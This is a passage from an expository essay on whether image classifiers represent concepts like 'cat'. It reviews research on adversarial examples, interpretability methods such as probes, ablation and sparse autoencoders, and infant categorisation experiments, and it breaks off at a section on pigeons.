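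Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to objections from other researchers in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). One of them, Gabriel Goh, showed that visible features could leak into the version with random labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature doesn't predict the label at first, but pushing each picture slightly towards its new label creates a weak connection that a network might learn from. The leak can't explain the result for shifted labels. A dog pushed towards "cat" still scores −0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would learn to call dogs cats. The scores in the bottom row are therefore better evidence than those above them, even though they are lower.

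Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was simply copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but argue that copying could help the second network classify ordinary photographs only if the copied features were useful for that task.

### Alterations with nothing to teach

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others with the same design and different random starting parameters. These alterations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations.

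Nakkiran then used the new alterations in the experiment with shifted labels. The second network classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned from the visible objects because the alterations contained nothing useful for it to learn.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which small changes could not disrupt any real pattern. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple rule could classify them correctly even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed after changes of 0.01. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

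Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had meant to claim that fixing a network's bugs would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples, not that all of them come from useful features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each case is. They tested every altered photograph that fooled a network on four copies of that network, trained from different random starts. The score is near 0 if the copies respond much as they did to the original photograph, and about 1 if their responses change as much as they would between two ordinary photographs with different labels. A low score suggests a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug, and a high score suggests a pattern that networks generally learn from the data.

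On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1 when each number could change by at most one brightness step. That share fell to 39.6% with three steps and 0.2% with eight. Bugs therefore account for most of the alterations limited to one step, and useful features for nearly all of those allowed eight. Bugs are also more fragile. After small rotations, crops and colour changes, 95.1% of standard alterations still produced the false label, but with alterations made by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

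Training can reduce one of the two weaknesses without reducing the other. One method, which searches for parameters that can change a little without raising the loss much, made bugs much rarer but left the useful features as easy to manipulate as before. It raised accuracy under one-step alterations from 66.5% to 79.1%, but under five-step alterations accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. These results support Engstrom and colleagues' reply.

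### How vulnerable are networks now?

Adversarial training helps with both weaknesses, though only up to a point. Crawford and colleagues report these accuracies for CNNs on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to any number | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 steps | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 steps | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 steps | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The networks and pictures here are small, and the attacks used the networks' own parameters, so the percentages don't carry over to the large models behind chatbots. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes adversarial examples as existing across essentially all neural networks. Alterations designed for one network also often fool others, so keeping a network's parameters secret is only a partial defence. Adversarial training is still the main remedy, but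 in this experiment it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by over six percentage points.

Rebuilding the training photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues did, protects a network much less than adversarial training does. When Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment with eight-step alterations, the network's accuracy was 2.0%.

### Useful for what?

A pattern that predicts labels might have no other use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares non-robust features to a meaningless mark that someone has planted in the training pictures of one class. A classifier could use the mark to get the labels right without learning anything about what the pictures show.

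They tested this by making sets of images that contained mainly the robust or mainly the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. They then trained new networks on these images in four ways. One method used labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

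On a collection with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 when the new network learned from labels, 0.14 when it learned to remove noise, and 0.07 when it learned to match pictures. Robust features scored 0.88, 0.86 and 0.78. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. These features came from a network trained on labels, which favored the new network that learned from labels, but the researchers found that non-robust features taken from the other kinds of network didn't transfer well either.

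The patterns still predict labels on photographs the network has never seen, so the finding of the relabelled-image experiment still holds. But this result makes the patterns seem less like part of a concept. Someone who recognises cats by their ears can also use the ears to draw a cat or complete a half-hidden one, while the non-robust patterns seem to be of little use for comparable tasks.

Gorton and Lewis instead look for the cause in how networks store features. A network can store more features than it has separate room for by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Changing the image to raise each of them by 0.2 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, without adding anything cat-like to the image.

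*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, but hesitated to extend this finding to practical systems. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the link in small networks and found that it also works in reverse, since adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a full-sized image classifier, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in one and measure the effect.

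Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the overlaps between features in small networks predicted almost exactly which alterations would succeed. The share of alterations that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' features became more similarly arranged. Stevinson and colleagues think superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can also be vulnerable without it.

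Superposition is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together in superposition. But superposition weakens the sceptic's argument differently, because a network could have a good feature for cats and still call a dog a cat when activity from unrelated features spills over into it.

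### Can the alterations fool people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested the sceptic's assumption that people are immune to these alterations. They asked 38 people to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for each photograph. Each one appeared for about 0.07 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The researchers had added a layer to each of ten CNNs that blurred the picture much as the human eye does, then altered some of the photographs to make those CNNs misclassify the animal. They left out photographs of pets on large green lawns, since almost all of those pets were dogs.

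The alterations changed pixels by as much as 32 steps, enough for people to notice, but anyone with time to look could still recognise the animal. For comparison, participants also saw photographs with the alteration flipped upside down, which disturbed the image just as much but mostly didn't fool networks. Elsayed and colleagues found that the real alterations made people more likely to mistake a briefly shown cat for a dog.

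*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real alterations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.66, which is usually considered medium. Part of the explanation may be that the alterations hid important parts of the animals, since people still made more errors with the real alterations when they had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs (13.5%, compared with 8.9%).

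Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with nearly 400 people, no time limit, and changes of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither of the things the two versions were altered towards. For example, one version might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck.

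People chose the version that the networks favoured about 54 to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The confidence intervals were 53 to 55% in one experiment and 55 to 57% in the other two. The tendency appeared for every target class, grew with the size of the alteration, and was stronger when the alterations came from networks that relied more on shape.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people respond to adversarial images as networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of these images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and fell nearly to chance when controls were added, because people had been making educated guesses from colours and the limited choice of answers. Such guesses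 are less likely to explain agreement when both pictures are nearly identical versions of the same photograph.

This kind of alteration changes only a few human choices in a hundred, but it can change a network's answer almost every time. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are sensitive to the same statistical regularities in natural images, but that the visible animal normally has a much stronger influence on people than these regularities do.

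### Artefacts or regularities?

If the patterns are predictive, they might be features of cats that people have missed. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some may be real regularities of this sort, while others are artefacts of the way networks process images. Artefacts can be predictive too. Lens flare, for example, is a reliable sign that a bright light was in front of the camera, but the lens produces it, so it isn't a property of the light source. Good predictions alone therefore can't show which patterns are features of the animals.

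The experiments give mixed evidence. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on newly collected photographs of the same ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network trained on shifted labels still got 44% right, and the one trained on random labels got 55%, so the patterns aren't peculiar to the original test photographs. Networks with different designs also learn them, and people seem slightly sensitive to something similar. But Li and colleagues found that the patterns are of little use in other kinds of training, as one would expect of artefacts. None of these experiments links a pattern to anything in a cat, such as the fine structure of its fur, so a pattern could be a property of cats or of how cameras and file formats record them.

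The sceptic could still object even if the faint patterns are real regularities. Freiesleben grants that networks may learn reliable concepts that people don't use, but thinks adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn which features matter most. Even if the panda's fur looks gibbon-like to the classifier, the animal's shape should count for more. The same fault appeared in the classifier that called a clearly visible dog a cat because the dog was indoors. On this view, a network could respond to the faint patterns and still have the concept of a cat, as people apparently do, but only if it stopped relying on those patterns when the animal is clearly visible.

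## Is there anything inside the network that stands for a cat?

Altering pictures shows which features a network depends on, but not how the network stores them. On a model-based account of understanding this matters a great deal, because a network could label cats correctly without having anything inside it that stands for a cat. Researchers in a field called interpretability look for such things by examining the activity inside trained networks, often one unit at a time. (A unit, or neuron, is a single element of a layer. In a CNN it usually means one filter together with its activation map.)

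Freiesleben proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the network receives an instance of the concept. The second is that removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's functional role, meaning what the concept contributes to the network's answers. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the variable *m* represents mass, because raising *m* raises the predicted pull.

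Neither condition is enough on its own. A unit that responds to sofa fabric will be active for many photographs of cats. A first-layer filter for vertical edges may be essential for recognising cats, but it is just as active for teapots.

The cat score in the last layer of any accurate classifier trivially meets both conditions, because it is high for cats and the network could not answer "cat" without it. But this would also be true of a classifier that relied on sofas to identify cats. The harder question is whether anything in the earlier layers stands for a cat or its parts. Even if something does, Freiesleben means only that the network would represent cats as a scientific model represents its subject, not that it would have thoughts about them.

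### Google's cat neuron

The most famous candidate is a unit in a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 computers for three days. They trained it to reconstruct each frame from its internal activity while keeping that activity sparse. They then tested individual units on 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, counting a picture as a cat whenever the unit's activity passed a threshold. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly.

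That score is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "no cat" every time would score 64.8%. The unit made only about 28% fewer mistakes than that. The best simple filter, copied from a training picture, scored 67.2%. The researchers also chose the best unit and the best of 20 thresholds using the same pictures they scored it on, which will have raised the result a little.

Still, the unit had learned something about cats without any labels for them. The image that the researchers computed to activate it most strongly looked like a blurry cat's face. A similar unit for human faces reached 81.7% accuracy, which fell to 72.5% in a control experiment where the researchers removed the training frames in which a face detector had found a face. By Freiesleben's conditions, the cat neuron shows moderate coactivation. Its functional role is unknown, because Le and colleagues did not test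 how removing it would affect what the network could do.

### Images made to excite a unit

Computing the picture that most activates a unit has since become a standard method, called feature visualisation. It uses gradient descent much as training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters until the unit is as active as possible. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (*Zoom In*, 2020) combined such pictures with the photographs that activated each unit most, and also studied the weights between units. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and found units in it for curves, floppy ears and dogs' heads.

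Researchers traced how the network detects a dog's head across four layers. One set of units responds to the parts of a left-facing head, such as fur, eyes and snout, and a mirrored set responds to the parts of a right-facing head. Negative weights run between the two sets, so evidence for a left-facing head reduces the activity for a right-facing one. Later units have positive weights from both sets, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way. Position also matters. For example, the units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.

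InceptionV1 has units that respond to how the parts of a dog's head fit together, although detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement would have been simpler. This is surprising because InceptionV1 has the same design as GoogLeNet, one of the networks that mostly relied on texture in the texture experiments. Apparently, a network can rely on texture when it conflicts with shape and still have units that detect how the parts of a dog's head are arranged.

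The weights are better evidence than a correlation because they show how activity in one unit changes activity in another. Olah and colleagues also set the weights for the curve units by hand, following their own description of how the units work, and got units that behaved much like the originals. They note that other connections bypass the left and right pathways for the dog's head, and they left editing the weights to a later article. So they showed how the pathways affect later units, but not how much the final answer "beagle" depends on them.

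Many units are harder to describe. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these share no subtle property, because the computed pictures show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. They call units that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic". This unit's activity alone isn't enough for a later layer to distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a car.

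Freiesleben uses the same unit to argue that the method can mislead. Three runs with slightly different starting points and settings produced pictures in which people might see cat heads, car fronts or the bodies of bees. People also tend to look for concepts they already have. The work on adversarial examples suggests that a unit could respond to patterns in these pictures that nobody can see. Checking against real photographs, as Olah and colleagues did, addresses some of these problems. But neither the generated pictures nor the photographs can show whether the network gets worse at recognising cats when the unit is removed.

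### A photograph, a drawing and a name

Some units in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, unlike a unit that responds only to whiskers and fur. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a CNN version of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In its summary of their work, OpenAI describes a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. The researchers compare it to a neuron that neuroscientists found in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

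The word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so a shared visual feature can't explain why both activate the unit. That makes the unit more like a concept than anything in InceptionV1. However, the unit responds equally to spiders and Spider-Man, so it seems to stand for a theme in internet captions that is broader than the concept of a spider.

Another unit responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". OpenAI reports that exciting this unit could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the unit plays a role in classification, but the researchers excited it by changing the image rather than the unit itself, so other units may have contributed to the mistake. The mistake is also odd for a system with good concepts of dogs and piggy banks, since a person who saw dollar signs written across a photograph of a poodle would still recognize the poodle.

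The team also looked for a San Francisco unit and couldn't find one, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They suspect the model spreads this information over many units. If so, a network could contain something that stands for cats even if nobody can find a single unit for them.

### Matching units to concepts, and removing them

Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017 to measure how closely a unit matches a concept, instead of relying on a researcher's impression of the unit. The method uses pictures in which people have marked the region each concept covers. A computer finds the regions where a unit is most active, then divides the area where they overlap the marked regions by the total area covered by either.

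Suppose a cat covers 400 squares of a grid and a unit is active in 200 squares, 60 of which are on the cat. The score is 60 / (400 + 200 − 60), or about 11%. Freiesleben objects that the method counts a unit as a detector at a score of just 4%, which here would take only 24 squares of overlap. The best units that Bau and colleagues show score no higher than 30%. In the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the 4% threshold. Only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit, while "airplane" had up to 37.

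A unit can score low and still be a good detector, though. One that responded to every cat's face and to nothing else would score only 25% for "cat" if the face covered a quarter of the animal. The matches also got worse when Bau and colleagues mixed the units together mathematically, so they aren't accidents.

Räz objects that the method can only choose from concepts that people have labelled, so even the best match may be poor. For example, a unit that appears to detect aeroplanes may instead detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars. A real example is a unit in InceptionV1 whose activity correlates best with "cat" but which seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

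Researchers test a unit's role in the network by ablation, which means removing the unit, usually by setting its output to zero. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit rarely lowers overall accuracy by much but clearly lowers it for some classes. Freiesleben puts the average loss for an affected class at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. He infers that even removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little to stop the network recognising aeroplanes.

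Later results make that inference doubtful. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), researchers removed several units at once from one layer of a network that classifies scenes. They ranked the layer's 512 units by importance to each kind of scene. The table gives the results for ski resorts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and for all the network's scenes, where it would be right 0.27% of the time.

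| Units removed | Recognising ski resorts | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. So a small group of units can be both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing one class, even though no single unit is.

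This largely meets the second condition, but the researchers chose the units for their effect on accuracy, not because people had matched them to a concept. Twenty units that matter for recognizing ski resorts could include snow detectors, which would make the group more like the husky classifier's shortcut than a concept of a ski resort.

### Five features in two units

A network can give one unit several meanings or spread one meaning over several units. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlapping storage that may also help to explain adversarial examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates it with very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions.

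When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

To see how that can work, call the features cat, dog, car, tree and boat, and place them in that order around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The activity of the two units is a point on the plane, and the network reads each feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction. If only a cat is present, the readings are:

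- cat: 1
- dog and boat: cos 72° ≈ 0.31 each
- car and tree: cos 144° ≈ −0.81 each

Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only the cat reading. If the picture shows both a cat and a car, their contributions add up, so cat and car get 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 each, and dog gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same steps then leave only the dog reading, although there is no dog in the picture. The arrangement saves space, but it works only if the features seldom occur together.

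InceptionV1 seems to do something similar on a larger scale. Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They suggest that this frees units for other uses and does no harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. (A dog looking out of a car window would presumably be a harder case.)

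The example also shows why removing single units can give confusing results. If the first unit measures the horizontal position of the point, it is most active for cats but also somewhat active for dogs and boats. Removing it erases the cat completely and leaves dog and car pointing the same way, differing only in strength. Superposition therefore suggests applying Freiesleben's conditions to directions, meaning particular combinations of activity across many units. A concept could meet both conditions as a direction even if no individual unit meets either.

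### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find a direction is with a linear probe. Researchers show a network pictures with and without cats, record the activity of one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from that activity. The classifier's weights give the direction. If the classifier also succeeds on new pictures, the layer contains information about cats.

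Such information may play no part in the network's answers. In a milder case, the bird classifiers whose last layer researchers retrained had good information about the birds but gave it too little weight. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probes produced a rich catalogue of what networks contain, but warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

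In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues added a test, known as TCAV, of whether a network uses a concept. After finding a direction for the concept, they measured whether moving a layer's activity slightly along it changed the network's answers. They found, for example, that a network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines. However, the direction depends on the examples used to define it. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the set, the direction for "basketball" may really be a direction for "orange". Similarly, a direction for "cat" could really be a direction for "sofa" if only the cat pictures contain sofas.

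Probes also require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the most widely used recent method, does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity *e* of a layer as a sum of directions *d*, each multiplied by a strength *z*:

```
e  ≈  z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m
```

There are usually more directions than units, and training keeps most of the strengths at or near zero for any one picture. Given enough points from the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would recover the five directions. Researchers then look at the pictures in which each direction is strongest and try to say what it stands for.

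Researchers disagree about how well this works on current vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three collections of photographs. To measure whether a feature has a meaning that can be put into words, they had one model describe each part of a photograph. A language model then read the descriptions for five photographs, along with the feature's activity in each part, and guessed what the feature stood for. It used this guess to predict the feature's activity in ten other photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 would be perfect.

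The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the networks' activity, but the average scores for their features ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with these scores or with each other. On one measure, based on whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another, the features scored at most 0.11, although earlier work using whole images instead of patches had reached about 0.6.

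The low scores may not be due entirely to the features, since a description in words leaves out much of what a picture contains. When 16 people did the same task for two features, which they mostly recognised as branches and water, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. That correlation is based on only 14 pictures and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

All of these measures concern coactivation or the arrangement of the directions, so a feature could get a perfect score without the network using it. The features also may not belong to the network at all. Barez and colleagues list as a known problem of autoencoders that retraining one from a different random start can produce different features. If a cat feature appeared in one run but not the next, it would be hard to argue that the autoencoder had simply found something already in the network.

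### Testing for concepts with made-up shapes

Most of these methods test only one of the two conditions. Lovering and Pavlick tried to test several together, using Fodor's theory of concepts as their standard and images whose structure they controlled completely. Each image shows a few rectangles, ovals or polygons in a horizontal, vertical or ring-shaped layout, with clean or fuzzy edges. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes with invented names, such as "dax" for ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges.

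The researchers used five networks and 1,000 training images per class. One network was a CNN already trained on ImageNet, two were versions of CLIP (a CNN and a vision transformer), and two were CNNs trained only on the new images. The researchers put a linear classifier on top of each network to predict the class, and used linear probes to check for each property. To remove a property, they found the direction that best separated its values, such as horizontal and vertical, and erased the activity along it.

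| Test | What a network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label when a relevant property changes and everything else stays the same | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Type | Represent "vertical" in the same way for ovals, rectangles and polygons | Mostly passed |
| Modularity | Keep shape and edges readable after the removal of layout | Largely passed |
| Causality | Lose the ability to use layout in choosing a label after the removal of layout | Failed by all five |

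Some of the passes were qualified. In a harder version of the grounding test, each class had its own colour in 99% of the training images. The three networks with earlier training still got about 75% right when colour no longer helped, far above the 5.6% expected from guessing. For the type test, the researchers trained probes on some classes and tested them on others. Probes trained on each property in only one class were right about 75% of the time, and those trained on more varied examples did better. When the training examples had little variety, removing one property sometimes damaged the others too.

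The important result is the failure on causality. After the researchers removed layout, the probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier still distinguished horizontal classes from vertical ones far more often than chance. So the classifier didn't depend on what the probe had detected. In Freiesleben's terms, the researchers had found parts of the networks that met the first condition but failed the second.

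Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" separately from "oval" and "horizontal", and use only the "dax" representation to choose the label. They looked for signs that the networks build "dax" from those parts in successive layers. The networks recognised the parts first, and the probes and the classifier had roughly the same overall error rates, but they mostly made mistakes on different images until the last layer.

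They also say their method may be partly responsible for the result. It removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, they applied it only to the network's final output, and their reported results come from erasing only the most prominent direction. If a network stores layout in two places, erasing one leaves the other for the classifier to use. Erasing more directions didn't help because it damaged every property, including the ones that should have been left intact. A better removal method might reverse the result, and the researchers name newer ones that could be worth trying.

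### Does a cat need a feature of its own?

Olah and colleagues take the optimistic view that features are the basic units of neural networks, that people can understand most of them, and that similar ones form in different networks. They call these claims speculative and admit that their evidence for the third is anecdotal. But they report spending thousands of hours studying individual units, and the detail of the dog-head pathways is hard to explain if researchers are only imagining the features.

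Freiesleben agrees that networks probably learn some human concepts. One reason is that engineers can reuse a trained network for a new task, which would hardly work if it had learned only the quirks of one dataset. But he rejects the idea that single units represent these concepts. He adds that networks don't seem to need units devoted to particular classes, since Leavitt and Morcos found in experiments that discouraging such units during training can even improve performance.

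Other critics go further and dispute what they call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes consists of features, each with its own direction and a single meaning that people could understand. The critics accept that networks represent some things as directions, but they doubt that a complete list of directions would explain a network, partly because it is unclear what should be on the list. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, but a large enough autoencoder could list all nine combinations instead, and an even larger one could have a feature for every training image. It is also unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a collection of features for different breeds.

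They also object that a cat feature would explain less than it seems to. If a network recognises a cat by activating its cat feature, we still have to explain how cats activate that feature, and the explanation must eventually rest on processes in which nothing stands for a cat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that knowledge can be tacit in this way. A chess program could always move its knights correctly because of how its many parts work together, without any part that states the rule. A classifier might sort cats from dogs in the same way.

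If that is right, searching for the part that represents cats could fail even in a network with an excellent model of them. That failure would matter little on an ability-based account. It would be a bigger problem for a model-based account, which needs some way to distinguish a tacit model of cats from a collection of habits that happens to give the right answers. Freiesleben asks for less. He says he would be convinced by a network in which individual units are active for human concepts and removing those units destroys what those concepts do. The scene classifier comes close for groups of 20 units, but nobody in these experiments removed a set of units or a direction that people had independently identified as "cat" and showed that the network could then recognise everything except cats.

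## How do networks compare with infants, animals and adults?

Infants, pigeons and monkeys can also learn to sort pictures into kinds, though none of them can say what a cat is or why they count something as one. If they still have a concept of a cat, it seems unfair to deny one to a network that does the same thing. Much depends on what experiments with infants and animals found, and on how much the researchers were willing to conclude.

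### Infants who look longer at the new animal

Young infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, used this tendency to test whether infants aged three and four months can tell cats from dogs. Each infant saw 12 photographs of cats, two at a time, for 15 seconds a pair. The researchers then showed a new cat and a new dog side by side for 10 seconds, swapped their positions, and showed them again. An experimenter timed the infant's gaze without knowing which animal the infant had seen earlier. An infant who had grouped the cats together should find the new cat familiar and look longer at the dog.

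The infants who had first seen cats spent 65.1% of their looking time on the dog. A second group, who had first seen 12 dogs, spent only 50.2% of their time on the new cat. The category infants formed from cats therefore excluded dogs, but the one they formed from dogs included cats. Infants do learn something from seeing dogs, because in another experiment those who had seen dogs looked longer at a bird. Infants who saw a cat and a dog without any earlier pictures showed no preference, so the first group's result wasn't due to a general liking for dogs.

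Each group had only 12 infants, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though later experiments found the same asymmetry. Quinn and colleagues suspected that the asymmetry arose because the dogs in their photographs varied more than the cats. When they used a less varied set of dogs, two new groups of infants spent 63.4% and 65.1% of their looking time on the cat.

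The backgrounds in these photographs were plain, such as grass or sky, but infants could still have used them to tell cats from dogs. Later experiments with animals cut out and mounted on white card make that unlikely. Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, found that infants needed only the face and the outline of the head to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. According to *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), infants can tell the two apart from silhouettes alone.

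Even so, Quinn and colleagues call these infants' categories perceptual rather than conceptual, because they are based on surface features. They assume that infants of this age know little else about dogs. In their view, a conceptual category also lets a person infer properties that can't be seen and explain why all dogs are one kind of thing.

### A network with ten measurements

If infants were only picking up regularities in the pictures, a very simple network might do the same. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, tested this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its ten inputs were measurements of each animal in the infants' pictures, such as leg length, ear length and nose width. The network had to compress these into eight middle units before reproducing them at its ten outputs.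 They treated the network's error as the equivalent of looking time, on the theory that an infant keeps looking at a picture until it has formed a good internal representation of it.

In one version, they trained each network on 12 animals until it reproduced them to a fixed standard. Networks trained on cats then had an average error of 0.26 for a new cat and 0.45 for a new dog. For networks trained on dogs, the errors were much closer together, at 0.35 for a new dog and 0.41 for a new cat.

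Nose width shows why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dogs' noses averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20, while the cats' averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average cat's nose is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations from the dogs' average, which is narrow for a dog but not strange. The average dog's nose is over four standard deviations from the cats' average. On all ten measurements together, half the cats fell within the usual range for dogs, but only 2 of the 18 dogs fell within the usual range for cats.

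Networks trained on eight of one animal and four of the other still showed the asymmetry. This predicted that infants would show it too, even though seeing some of each animal might have made cats and dogs easier to separate. The prediction held. Infants who had seen mostly cats spent 58.3% of their time on the new dog, and those who had seen mostly dogs spent 47.7% on the new cat.

In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) also changed how much the animals' features varied. For the first set of pictures, they chose dogs that looked alike and cats that varied widely, so that most of the dogs' measurements fell inside the cats' range. For the second, they chose cats and dogs whose measurements overlapped very little, but kept the dogs more varied than the cats. The network predicted that the asymmetry would reverse with the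 first set and disappear with the second. The table shows the share of looking time infants gave to the animal they had not seen before, including the original result from Quinn and colleagues.

| Pictures | Saw cats, tested with a new dog | Saw dogs, tested with a new cat |
|---|---|---|
| Original: most cats within the dogs' range | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| Reversed: most dogs within the cats' range | 56.1% | 72.7% |
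| Little overlap, dogs still more varied | 61.3% | 63.0% |

Both predictions held (the 56.1% was not reliably different from chance). French and colleagues also asked ten adults to sort the new pictures into two categories of their own choosing. All ten chose cats and dogs, and nobody made more than one mistake in a set of 36. The choice of pictures therefore changed what the infants learned but made no difference to the adults, who already knew about cats and dogs. French and colleagues conclude that the infants formed their categories during the experiment, from the statistics of the pictures they saw.

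Infants might already have categories that this task doesn't bring out. *Categorical Perception of Species in Infancy* reports evidence of this from images that blend cats and dogs in different proportions. Infants' reactions to pairs of images that crossed the boundary between cats and dogs suggested that they had separate categories for the two animals before the experiment.

The match between infants and networks is also less secure than it looks. The researchers measured the noses and ears for the network, whereas an infant or a CNN has to find them in the image. *The importance of feature distribution and correlation* (Mermillod, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2013) also showed that the asymmetry depended on how those measurements were correlated. In real animals they tend to increase together, so a cat with a bigger head usually has longer legs. The asymmetry disappeared when the same kind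 of network was given artificial data with the original spreads but much stronger correlations.

It also disappears in infants by the age of ten months. One explanation is that older infants know more about cats and dogs. Mermillod and colleagues suggest instead that older infants may have become sensitive to correlations, in which case the network would model them better than it models younger infants. Mareschal and colleagues claimed only that autoencoders are "part of the same class of learning systems" as those infants use for perceptual categories, and they said that building a model is not building an infant.

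### Pigeons, and what they find hard

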